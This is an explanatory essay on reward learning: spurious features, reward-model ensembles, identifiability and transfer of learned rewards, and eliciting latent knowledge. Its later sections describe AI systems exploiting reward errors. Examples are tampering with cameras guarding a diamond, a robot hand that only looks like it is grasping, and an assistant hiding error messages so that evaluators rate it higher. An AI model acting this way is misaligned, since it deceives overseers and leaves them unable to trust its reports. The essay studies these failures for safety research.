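The learned rewards gave the failing robots higher scores than the successful ones, so poor optimisation did not cause the failures. In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. Over those trajectories, the distance to the mouth is almost the same as the signed difference in position, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth. The network learned the signed difference, so the robot received extra reward for moving the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. A better list of features would not have prevented this, because the spoon's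 position is a relevant feature, but training on trajectories that overshot the mouth and were labelled as bad might have prevented it.

In the reaching task, the harm came from features irrelevant to the goal. Fast-moving arms had slightly higher true rewards in the training data, so the robot folded its arm and spun. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds. This qualifies Milli and colleagues' finding that extra features are much safer than missing ones. A flexible network with many inputs has more chances to fit a coincidental pattern than the robot in Milli and colleagues' study, which only had to learn feature weights.

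Tien and colleagues ran two further tests on missing information. When the reward network could not observe the food, the robot's success rate in feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because it brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the contents. In the scratching task, the network could observe everything relevant, but it had to combine the contact point, its previous position and the force into the concept of a proper scratch. More data and larger networks did not help, but performance rose sharply when the researchers added one feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched.

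Broad pretraining could plausibly supply a concept like scratching, which is a strong reason to start from a pretrained network. But it could not reveal food that the network never observes. It also might not correct the error about the mouth, because the labels are consistent with both interpretations and a pretrained network may represent both.

Similar coincidences occur in text. Evaluators often prefer longer answers, so reward models learn to favour length even when it adds nothing. One remedy is to train on ties, pairs of answers that the evaluators consider equally good. Training on a tie between a short and a long answer brings their rewards closer together, which reduces the reward for length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses the ties that have the most influence on such features. The ties add a distinction that the original labels lacked, but somebody has to collect pairs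 that differ in the relevant feature.

### How the base network shapes the reward

When the preference labels don't determine how a reward model should score a response, the score depends partly on the weights the network had before fine-tuning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Helping or Herding?*, a study of ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models in the hope that their errors will cancel out. They pretrained the same language model five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

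The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new pairs from the same source, but their scores for unusual responses differed. When each model selected the best of 16 candidates, two models from different pretraining runs selected different responses more than half the time. If one model selected a response, others from the same pretraining run also scored it highly, while models from different runs scored it significantly lower. Fine-tuning changed every weight in these networks but did not remove the effects of the pretraining seed.

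An ensemble whose members share a pretraining run therefore provides less protection than its size suggests. On a summarising task with the largest models, single reward models selected summaries that a larger reward model preferred to the original system's 85.3% of the time. Ensembles from one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and ensembles from five runs reached 90%. The members of the ensembles that need the least compute share even more. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that attach several linear heads to one shared network, and cites a comparison in which ensembles using LoRA resisted exploitation better. This fits the distance limit, because two situations that the shared network places close together are close for every head, so the heads can hardly disagree about them.

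Even reward models from five separate pretraining runs shared errors. After training against such an ensemble, a chatbot wrote about half of its answers as lists. In the human data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers. Summaries doubled in length, and a system trained for factual accuracy began leaving out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction once the responses no longer resemble the training data. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and shared an architecture, a source of text and a set of labels. The study cannot show which of these caused the shared errors.

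The base network can also influence which values a reward model favours. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on one of two open language models, Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", or with communion, such as "friends". The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. In an earlier comparison of two reward models trained by the same developer on the same preference data, the Llama version gave its top scores to forms of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to forms of "Love".

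Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and that many still left a gap between each of them and a third base, Qwen. The original language models' word probabilities already showed the same preferences for agency or communion.

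Neither "Freedom" nor "Love" is a wrong answer, and the labels probably contain little information about which is greater. When the labels don't settle a question, something else determines the answer, just as a penalty on large weights led to (1, 1) for the delivery robot when one variable became two. Christian and colleagues tested single-word answers and one pair of values in the most detail. They also trained their own models with LoRA, so full fine-tuning might shift the base network's preferences further.

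### Reading and editing the features

An engineer can read a list of 15 driving features and notice that one is missing. The several thousand numbers in an embedding are much harder to check, because a single number usually contributes to many concepts. Sparse autoencoders partly solve this problem. They are small networks that learn to rewrite an embedding as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and to reconstruct the original embedding from them. Each new feature tends to correspond to a recognisable theme.

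Zhang and colleagues built a reward model on such features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a language model, discarded the later layers and learned one weight for each sparse feature. They kept the autoencoder frozen while training the layers before it. Another language model then described each feature from passages that activated it. A feature for privacy, respect and ethical communication had a positive weight, and one for derogatory language had a negative weight. When the researchers multiplied the weight of the most safety-related feature by a constant, the scores of safe answers to safety questions rose and other scores hardly changed.

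The resulting model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a strong conventional model. Replacing the pretrained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, and training that instead, lowered the score to 68.4. This supports the favourable view of pretraining, because the features came from ordinary web text without anyone listing them, and they made the labels more useful.

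The descriptions of the features are only approximate. The "derogatory" feature also responded to a joke about nationalities in a bar and to advice on living frugally under an alias, so its weight penalises these too. The descriptions also apply only to the finished network. If engineers retrained the earlier layers, they would have to check the descriptions again because the features could change, just as a robot's reward head can fail when its latent space drifts.

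*SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to look for safety-related features in an existing reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines cases where changing a text without altering its meaning reverses the model's preference. These cases differ clearly from normal ones in the sparse features but barely in the original embedding. Suppressing the features responsible corrected many of the errors without retraining.

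Finding a particular concept among the sparse features is harder. *BiasReducer* (2026) points out that a sparse decomposition does not determine which feature stands for which attribute. To tie a chosen feature to length, its method therefore uses measured differences in length and answers rewritten to be longer or shorter. This small case of ontology identification is solvable because anyone can count words and rewrite an answer to be longer. The method helps less with a concept that people cannot measure or vary on purpose, where the programmers still face what Arbital called unknown representation.

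Correcting a known feature can also have side effects. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the parts of an embedding that should affect the reward from those that should not, and makes the reward less sensitive to length and flattering phrases. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated features at once, so a chatbot that can no longer gain reward by writing at length may gain it by agreeing with the user or sounding confident. Longer answers are also sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 comparison of two methods for removing the influence of length. Both lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

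## When does a learned reward keep its meaning in a new setting?

The main reason to infer a reward instead of copying the evaluator's actions is that the reward should still apply where those actions no longer work. If a building closes a corridor on a porter's route, a system can no longer copy that exact route, but it can use the porter's reasons for choosing it to find another. Engineers therefore hope to learn a reward in one setting, such as a simulator, and use it to train an agent for another.

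A setting can change in three ways. The dynamics can change while the states stay the same, as when a new wall changes where a turn leads. The inputs can change while the features stay the same, as when the delivery robot has to count broken vases in a building whose vases look different. Or the representation can change, as when engineers retrain the world model and the states or latent variables that the reward was defined over no longer exist. Most of the theory on transferring learned rewards is about new dynamics.

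### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Shehab and colleagues point out that someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. A reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Maximum-entropy IRL can rule out this constant reward, which would predict random behaviour, but a large family of other rewards still fits the observed behaviour.

Ng, Harada and Russell described this family in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. Then add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move from a state s to a state s′:

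R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, because the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that shaping adds the same constant to the return of every policy from a given start. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change certain to preserve the best policies when nothing further is known about the environment.

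Engineers sometimes add shaping on purpose because it can speed up learning. In reward learning, shaping causes trouble because the algorithm may learn a shaped reward without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent starts at A. Going left takes it to B and earns a true reward of 0, going right takes it to C and earns 1, and the episode ends after one further step. Let γ = 1, and let the learned reward include a shaping term whose potential is 5 at B and 0 everywhere else.

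| Move | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left from A | 0 | 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Right from A | 1 | 1 |
| Leaving B | 0 | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Leaving C | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving D | 0 | 0 |

The learned total is 5 − 5 = 0 for going left and 1 for going right, the same as under the true reward. If someone moves a wall so that left leads to D, the table still gives 5 for going left from A, but the agent no longer passes through B, where it used to lose the 5. The learned total is now 5 for left and 1 for right, so an agent trained on the table goes left and gets a true reward of 0, when it could have had 1 by going right.

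More demonstrations in the original environment would not have prevented this. Both columns of the table have the same totals, so the maximum-entropy model predicts from either one that the evaluator goes right 73% of the time.

The ambiguity grows with the environment. Rolland and colleagues, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), start from a policy π that takes every action with some probability, and choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then makes π optimal in the entropy-regularised sense and gives each state the chosen value:

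r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

There is one free number for each state. Even if the evaluator's policy were known perfectly, Abbeel and Ng's grid would leave 16,384 free numbers, one for each square.

A short, fixed list of features removes much of this freedom, because most shaped rewards are not weighted sums of those features. This is an advantage as long as the true reward is such a sum. If designers instead include a separate feature for every combination of state and action, to avoid leaving anything out, the reward can again express every shaping.

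### What comparisons can settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain possible given unlimited data of each kind. Suppose evaluators compare whole trajectories, from a starting state to the end, and choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model. Their choices can't distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it if all starting states have the same potential. Comparing complete episodes from A would not expose the error in the table, because the totals are correct.

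Comparisons of fragments are more informative. If evaluators see only the first move, they would prefer right 73% of the time under the true reward, but left 98% of the time under the learned table. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every transition that can occur in the environment.

This result assumes that evaluators judge a fragment only by the rewards inside it. People may instead prefer a fragment because of where it leads. Someone who knows that B is close to something valuable could favour the move to B, and a reward fitted to their answers would then contain something very like a potential. The proof also needs the exact probability of each answer, which would require asking the same question a great many times.

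Even perfect answers do not determine the reward for transitions that cannot occur. If the reward may depend on where a move ends, the reward for "left from A to D" is specified separately from the reward for "left from A to B", and no evaluator could have seen the first transition before the wall moved.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

The table failed because it attached a reward to the action of going left, wherever that led. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) proposes rewards that depend only on the current state. In the example, such a reward has one number for B and one for C, and the demonstrations fix the difference between them at 1. The reward cannot contain a potential at B alone, because that would change this difference.

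To generalise this, they call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. They prove that if all states are linked and the true reward depends only on the state, any state-only reward that reproduces the evaluator's policy must equal the true reward plus a constant. Such a reward would produce the right policy under any dynamics. They also prove that when the true reward depends only on the state, only a state-only reward can do this.

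The argument works when each action has a definite result. It can fail when results are random, although Fu and colleagues state the theorem generally. For example, suppose an environment has states 0 and 1, and the next state is 0 with a probability of 75% whatever the agent does. An agent that wants to be in state 1 and an agent that wants to avoid it behave identically because neither can influence the next state, even though the two states are linked and both rewards depend only on the state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, later gave necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering rewards that do not depend on actions.

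To learn a state-only reward in practice, Fu and colleagues train two networks against each other. A classifier learns to tell the evaluator's moves from the agent's, and the agent learns to make moves that the classifier mistakes for the evaluator's. The classifier scores a move with

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h can absorb any shaping, so g can represent the reward. The engineers then discard h, keep g fixed, and train a new agent on g in a changed environment. This is a harder test than checking whether the reward predicts the evaluator's choices, because the new agent will find whatever behaviour g rewards.

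In random environments with 16 states, the method recovered the true reward, and a new agent trained on it behaved optimally when the dynamics changed. When the reward could also depend on the action, the method instead learned how much better each action was than its alternatives under the old dynamics. An agent trained on that reward did only slightly better than chance in the new environment.

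In the second test, the demonstrations went around the left side of a wall in a maze, but in the new version the only way through was on the right. Agents trained on the state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Agents trained on the rewards that depended on actions took the old path, which was now blocked.

The third test changed the agent's body. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new agent trained on the learned reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs. The policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8, and an earlier IRL method scored about −44. But an agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, more than twice as much as the agent trained on the learned reward. The learned reward preserved the direction of travel well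 enough for the agent to develop an entirely new gait, which is impressive, but Fu and colleagues' description of their transfer results as "near-optimal" is too generous here.

State-only rewards cannot directly express preferences about actions. If a driver dislikes braking hard, the reward can reflect this only if the designers record braking as part of the state. Restricting the reward to states also provides no information about places that nobody visited. In the example, the demonstrations show that C is worth 1 more than B, but they don't determine D's value. Skalse and colleagues note that if the new environment leads to very different states from the old one, the reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

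### When the reward depends on where a move ends

Many rewards are naturally defined by the results of actions. The delivery robot's designers might reward "opening the door and finding the addressee". This reward depends on the state before the action, the action and the state after it. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards of this form are especially hard to transfer when the results of actions are random.

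Suppose an action leads to state B or state C with equal probability, and the true rewards are 0 for B and 2 for C, for an average of 1. A learned reward of 199 for B and −197 for C also has an average of 1, so the evaluator's behaviour fits it equally well. If the dynamics change and the action leads to B three-quarters of the time, the true average falls to 0.5, while the learned average becomes (3 × 199 − 197)/4 = 100.

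For any number, not only 100, some pair of rewards averages 1 under the old probabilities and that number under the new ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every state and action whose results have changed, a reward that fits the training data perfectly can have any average value in the new environment. A small change in the probabilities is enough. In practice, a penalty on large weights would make 199 and −197 unlikely.

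This particular ambiguity disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and the action. The designers' choice of inputs to φ therefore affects transfer even before they choose any features. If φ also takes the action's outcome as input, it can express more of what people want, but the learning algorithm has more ways to learn a reward that is wrong in new settings.

### Demonstrations from several environments

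Another remedy is to watch the evaluator under different dynamics. After the wall has moved, the learned table predicts that the porter goes left 98% of the time, but the porter actually goes right 73% of the time, so a few demonstrations are enough to reject the table. Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, if the evaluator follows the maximum-entropy model. Demonstrations under two different discount factors can also be enough.

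"Sufficiently different" has an exact meaning. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains it in terms of shaping. A false reward survives both sets of demonstrations if one potential turns the true reward into it under the first dynamics, and another potential does so under the second. Rolland and colleagues turn this into a test that a computer can run. Let P₀ and P₁ be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let E be a table that matches each state–action pair to its state. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when

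rank[E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. Each block of this matrix has one column per state and describes every shaping that its environment allows. Both environments always allow a constant to be added, so 2|S| − 1 is the highest rank possible, and it means that they have no other shaping in common.

All this assumes perfect knowledge of the evaluator's policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the test can be badly misleading when there are only demonstrations. Its example uses the environment described above, in which actions have no effect, and a second in which they have almost none. In the second, the next state is 0 with probability 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β. The true reward is 1 in state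 1 and 0 in state 0.

The rank test succeeds for any β above zero. But if β is 0.01, the evaluator chooses the action in question about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and about 50.2% of the time under its exact opposite. Telling the two rewards apart would take tens of thousands of observed choices. With less data, an algorithm could return the opposite reward, and an agent trained on it would perform poorly in any environment where actions matter.

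They therefore measure the angles between the two sets of shapings instead of using a yes-or-no test. Small angles mean that the environments leave nearly the same ambiguities in the reward. They also relax the goal, calling a reward ε-transferable to a group of environments if an agent trained on it loses at most ε of true reward in each one. They prove that two evaluators with the same reward and sufficiently different dynamics can guarantee this for all dynamics, while a single evaluator can guarantee it only for small changes to the original dynamics.

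### Measuring the distance between two rewards

To state such results, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour need a distance between rewards that ignores differences without consequences. The ordinary distance, calculated by subtracting one table from the other, includes those differences. In the A–D example, the learned and true tables rank the original routes identically, but they differ by 5 in one entry and by −5 in another, so the ordinary distance between them is √50, or about 7.1.

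Their distance is the smallest difference that remains after applying the most favourable shaping:

d(r, r′) = min ‖r − r′ + v‖, over every shaping v that the dynamics allow.

Before the wall moves, this distance is 0 for the A–D tables, because shaping explains the whole difference. After the wall moves, the available shapings are different, and no choice of potentials can remove the learned table's error of overrating left by 5 compared with right. The best shaping spreads this error evenly over the four entries on the two routes, 1.25 in each, so the distance is 2.5.

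Two rewards with a distance of zero in the training environment can therefore have a nonzero distance in another, so engineers comparing them have to choose which dynamics matter. Both rewards must also be tables over the same states and actions, because the calculation subtracts them entry by entry. It cannot compare a reward for clean grid squares with a reward for clean rooms.

### Tests in many unseen environments

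Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which the evaluator demonstrates. Moving some obstacles may be easy, while every demonstration takes a skilled person's time. Their algorithm first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it picks whichever environment would add the most information about the parts still in doubt. An environment is informative about part of the reward if changing that part would noticeably change the evaluator's behaviour there.

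Their guarantee for an unseen environment has two terms. The first is an error that shrinks in proportion to the total number of demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any training environment. More demonstrations in the same environments don't reduce this second term. The designers can reduce it only by adding a different kind of training environment.

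The method was tested in generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations, either from a set of ten training environments or from just one of them. In one kind of training set, transfer between any two environments was about equally weak, while in the other, some pairs were much more alike than others. The learned rewards were then used to train new policies in 1,000 unseen environments, and the worst loss of true reward was recorded.

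| Method | Worst loss (× 100), evenly varied training set | Worst loss (× 100), unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen for information | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Copying designed to withstand new dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |

The first row gives the results without the opening round of demonstrations in every environment. That round turned out to be longer than necessary. Choosing environments well helped most when the environments varied unevenly.

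The third and fourth rows go against the usual argument for learning a reward. With demonstrations from a single environment, the learned reward transferred worse than a plain copy of the evaluator's actions. A copied policy at least repeats behaviour that made sense in some setting, while an agent trained on a misleading reward finds new behaviour that exploits the reward's errors. Learning a reward helped only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

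In a further experiment with 100 small mazes, the algorithm often selected unsolvable mazes for demonstrations. When walls block all the goals, an evaluator who follows the maximum-entropy model wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary square is better than any other. By choosing such mazes, the algorithm did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn and saw 100.

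These results depend on the strong assumptions that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the learner knows, that the states are few enough to list, and that the simulated evaluators follow the assumed model. Villin and colleagues show that the guarantees degrade gradually if the evaluator is somewhat worse than the model predicts. They suggest extending the method to neural networks by treating the last hidden layer as φ and learning only the weights applied to it. This is the frozen embedding with a reward head, so the learned reward could not depend on anything the embedding fails to represent.

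### Successor features

Sometimes people's priorities change while the dynamics stay the same. For example, the staff might move their vases to a locked room and stop worrying about breakages. A robot that had stored only one policy would have to learn again, but successor features let it respond at once. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) defines them like Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, but with a separate list of totals, ψ^π(s, a), for each state s and first action a. The value of the action is w·ψ^π(s, a), so when the weights w change, the robot only has to redo this multiplication.

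Suppose the delivery robot has stored a careful policy and a fast one, with successor features that count packages delivered and vases broken. These are (3, 0) for the careful policy and (4, 1) for the fast one. With reward weights w = (1, −3), the careful policy has a value of 3 and the fast one 1. If the weights change to (1, −0.5), the careful policy's value stays at 3 but the fast one's rises to 3.5, so the robot switches without further training. At each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any of its stored policies. Researchers call this rule generalised policy improvement, and they can bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one.

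The standard guarantee requires the transition probabilities to stay the same, because ψ summarises what will happen after each action. Nikulski and colleagues relax this requirement by writing the transition probabilities, too, as a weighted sum of known features, with weights p for the new environment and q for an old one. Their bound has an extra error term that grows with the distance between p and q and is zero when they are equal. In a grid world with unseen combinations of rewards and dynamics, their agent chose the right action 93.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% for an earlier method.

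The states, the actions and both feature maps are still the same in every task. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) has the same limit. Its model predicts only how the results of different actions differ, since anything that happens regardless of the action cannot affect the choice. In principle, the full model can evaluate any bounded reward. The practical version stores only the totals of chosen features, and it is exact only for rewards that are weighted sums of those features. If the delivery robot's staff start to care about carpets, ψ has no entry for them to multiply by the new weight.

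### New inputs and new representations

When only the inputs change, the theory applies to the extent that the robot still computes the same features correctly. If a detector's output is always within δ of the true φ, the reward at each step is off by at most ‖w‖δ, and the discounted total by at most ‖w‖δ/(1 − γ). An agent that acts optimally on the detector's output loses at most twice this total. With w = (1, −3), δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most about 6.3, or roughly the value of six deliveries.

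Designers can measure a detector's average error on photographs from the new building, but the bound requires a limit on its error in every state, including the unusual ones that a trained agent seeks out. Rocamonde and colleagues showed with a hill-climbing car that a reward can depend heavily on how a scene looks. None of the identifiability theorems address this problem, because they assume the learner already has the states or features.

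The theorems don't cover a change of representation, because they assume a fixed set of states or features. A potential is a function on a shared set of states, the rank test compares two environments state by state, and successor features are sums of a single φ. When a retrained world model rotates its latent space, the environment stays the same, but even a reward that transfers perfectly to all dynamics may still fail, because "all dynamics" means all possible transitions between the original states.

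Experiments have not filled the gap either. Meinert and colleagues observe that common tests of continual learning often keep the state and action spaces fixed, although an agent's sensing may change once it is in use. After such a change, engineers would have to establish which new states correspond to which old ones before they could apply any of the results on transfer. The transfer theorems assume this correspondence, which ontology identification is supposed to find.

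## Does a reward model learn what is true or what its evaluators believe?

The results on transfer assume that evaluators respond to what happened, but in practice they respond to what they think happened. A reward fitted to mistaken judgements is wrong even if the environment and the representation never change.

In a 2015 example from Soares, an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the saved resources on improving the operator's life. Either way, it reports that the friend is safe, and the operator trusts the report. Going by observations alone, the operator may well prefer the second outcome, though most people would reject it if they knew the facts. Soares concludes that observations alone cannot capture human preferences.

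Suppose a feature map records only whether the operator receives a report of safety and how comfortable the operator's life is. The two outcomes are then (1, 0) and (1, 1), and any positive weight on comfort favours abandoning the friend. Designers could add a feature for the friend's actual safety, but the operator, who believes the report, would still rate the second outcome higher. Nothing in those ratings would lead a learning algorithm to give the new feature any weight. The stained carpet was missing from the features, whereas here the ratings favour abandoning the friend even when the friend's safety is included as a feature.

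### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a system that protects a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One network takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, a second network learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos the second network rates highly.

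Some of these actions could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering, so information about it is somewhere in the predictor's latent variables. This information is the "latent knowledge" of the title.

The obvious remedy is to give the predictor another head, called a reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply the right answers only in easy cases, where the actions are simple and any tampering is easy to see. Researchers hope the reporter will also answer correctly in harder cases.

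Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. They assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a network of variables linked by probabilities. The person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor has a variable for the contents of every point in space. The direct translator works out the person's variable from the predictor's variables. This is the translation T that de Blanc wanted to compute. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude from them.

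If a robber walks out with the diamond in full view, both reporters answer that it is gone. If he leaves a perfect fake, the translator still answers that the diamond is gone, but the simulator answers that it is there. The training data can't include the second case with the right label, because the people who write the labels can't detect the fake. When people label an example wrongly, the simulator reproduces the mistake and the translator doesn't, so errors in the data favour the simulator.

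### Why better data leads back to ontology identification

Christiano and colleagues then look for training data that would favour the translator. For each method they propose, they ask whether a bad reporter could still fit the data.

Someone could operate the building's machinery, try to fool the other observers, and label the results truthfully. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits the ninth. An observer who checks only three other weaknesses will miss the tampering, and so will a reporter that imitates the observer. But a reporter that checked all 100 would give the right answer while using only human concepts. It would fail later, when the system exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

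People could learn more about transistors, perhaps with the help of AI assistants. However, training a network to predict may find some regularities with far less computation than any process that ends in human understanding. People with limited computation could therefore still fail to understand some of the regularities the predictor uses.

The last proposal is for people to adopt whichever model of the world predicts the videos best, which would remove their disadvantage in knowledge. But that model may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people who reason with it could label only the observations themselves. Like Soares's programmers after the switch to nuclear physics, they would have no way to find the diamond in their model.

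Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the case where the predictor's model corresponds in some way to the human one and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which a network computes with quantities that people would not recognise as concepts, and don't expect the problem to arise mainly from new physics. They are unsure how much of their larger problem this case covers, and say it could be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

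The 2021 report also gives a reason to doubt Christiano's earlier argument that an agent could simply relearn its concepts in a new ontology. The agent might instead learn what people would conclude about diamonds, which would fit the same evidence.

If data cannot distinguish the translator from the simulator, a penalty on some property of the network might. A penalty on complexity seems to favour the translator, which needs only a rule for each concept, whereas the simulator has to contain a model of how a person reasons. But the translator's rules may get longer as the predictor grows, while the model of the person stays the same size. A penalty on computation has a similar weakness, but Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising because the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made.

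They also consider penalising reporters that wait for the finished video, since the translator could answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. This penalty fails when a robber will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, no one will believe in a theft whether or not he takes the diamond, so a bad reporter can answer "still there" before the predictor has worked out whether he does.

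All these counterexamples come from a deliberately pessimistic method, in which a proposal fails if it would go wrong in any plausible case. They show that the proposals are not guaranteed to work. Experiments are needed to find out how often real training would produce a human simulator.

### From reporters to reward models

A reward model has much the same structure. Its embedding corresponds to the predictor's latent variables, and its reward head corresponds to the reporter. Its labels are human judgements, so a head that scores responses by what evaluators would conclude can fit them perfectly.

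The comparison is closest when a rating depends on a fact that the evaluator could get wrong, such as whether a program works. It does not hold for matters of taste. If a user asks for a funny poem, the relevant fact is whether people laugh, so the reward model should predict their reaction.

The comparison is also weaker because a reward model may not encode the relevant facts. The predictor in the vault needed information about the tampering to forecast the video correctly, but a chatbot's reward model sees only a prompt and a response. If the response claims that a file is unchanged when the chatbot has altered it, nothing in the text may reveal the change. In that case, even a perfect translator could not recover the change from the reward model.

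Reward models are worse off than the reporter in one respect, because real training labels contain errors. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume error-free labels, which the two reporters fit equally well. When the labels contain errors, the simulator fits them better.

Dario Amodei and colleagues described an early case in 2017, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts that evaluators watched videos of the hand and sometimes gave positive feedback when it was only in front of the ball, because the hand seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's position.

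Suppose evaluators see 100 clips that all look like grasps and rate them all as good, but in 10 clips the hand is not holding the ball. The feature "looks grasped" predicts all 100 ratings, and "is grasped" predicts 90. A learner that allows for human error will still select the first. If its model sets the evaluators' error rate at 10% under either feature, a good rating for each of the 10 clips is nine times as probable under "looks grasped" as under "is grasped". The 10 ratings together are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as probable under "looks grasped".

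Suppose the engineers then discover the 10 bad clips and delete them. Both features predict all 90 remaining ratings, so the data, which had strongly favoured the wrong feature, no longer favour either one. The choice then depends on something other than the labels, as it did when the delivery robot's variable c became a and b.

The engineers would do better to keep the 10 clips and relabel them as bad. Then "is grasped" predicts all 100 ratings and "looks grasped" predicts 90. Relabelling is easy in a simulator, which stores the position of the ball. Elsewhere it requires a second camera or somebody who knows what happened. Christiano and colleagues favour extra sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool them all.

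### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Researchers call training against a reward model reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what this produces when the evaluators have only a partial view. Let s be the full sequence of states, O(s) the part that the evaluator observes, and G(s) the true total reward, or return. The evaluator's belief B(s′ | o) gives the probability of each possible sequence s′ after observing o. To the evaluator, the sequence s then appears to be worth

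G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all s′.

They assume evaluators choose between sequences by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to G_obs. If each state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs up to a constant. It therefore favours the policy with the highest average apparent return, J_obs, although the designers want the highest average true return, J.

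Their example is an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so an empty log could mean that an installation failed unseen or that the assistant never attempted one. Suppose the evaluator gives the first explanation a probability of 25%, and that the returns are as follows:

| Outcome | Log | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
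| Installation succeeds | Success message | 6 | 6 |
| Fails, error visible | Error message | −3 | −3 |
| Fails, error hidden | Empty | −6 | −1.5 |
| Not attempted | Empty | 0 | −1.5 |

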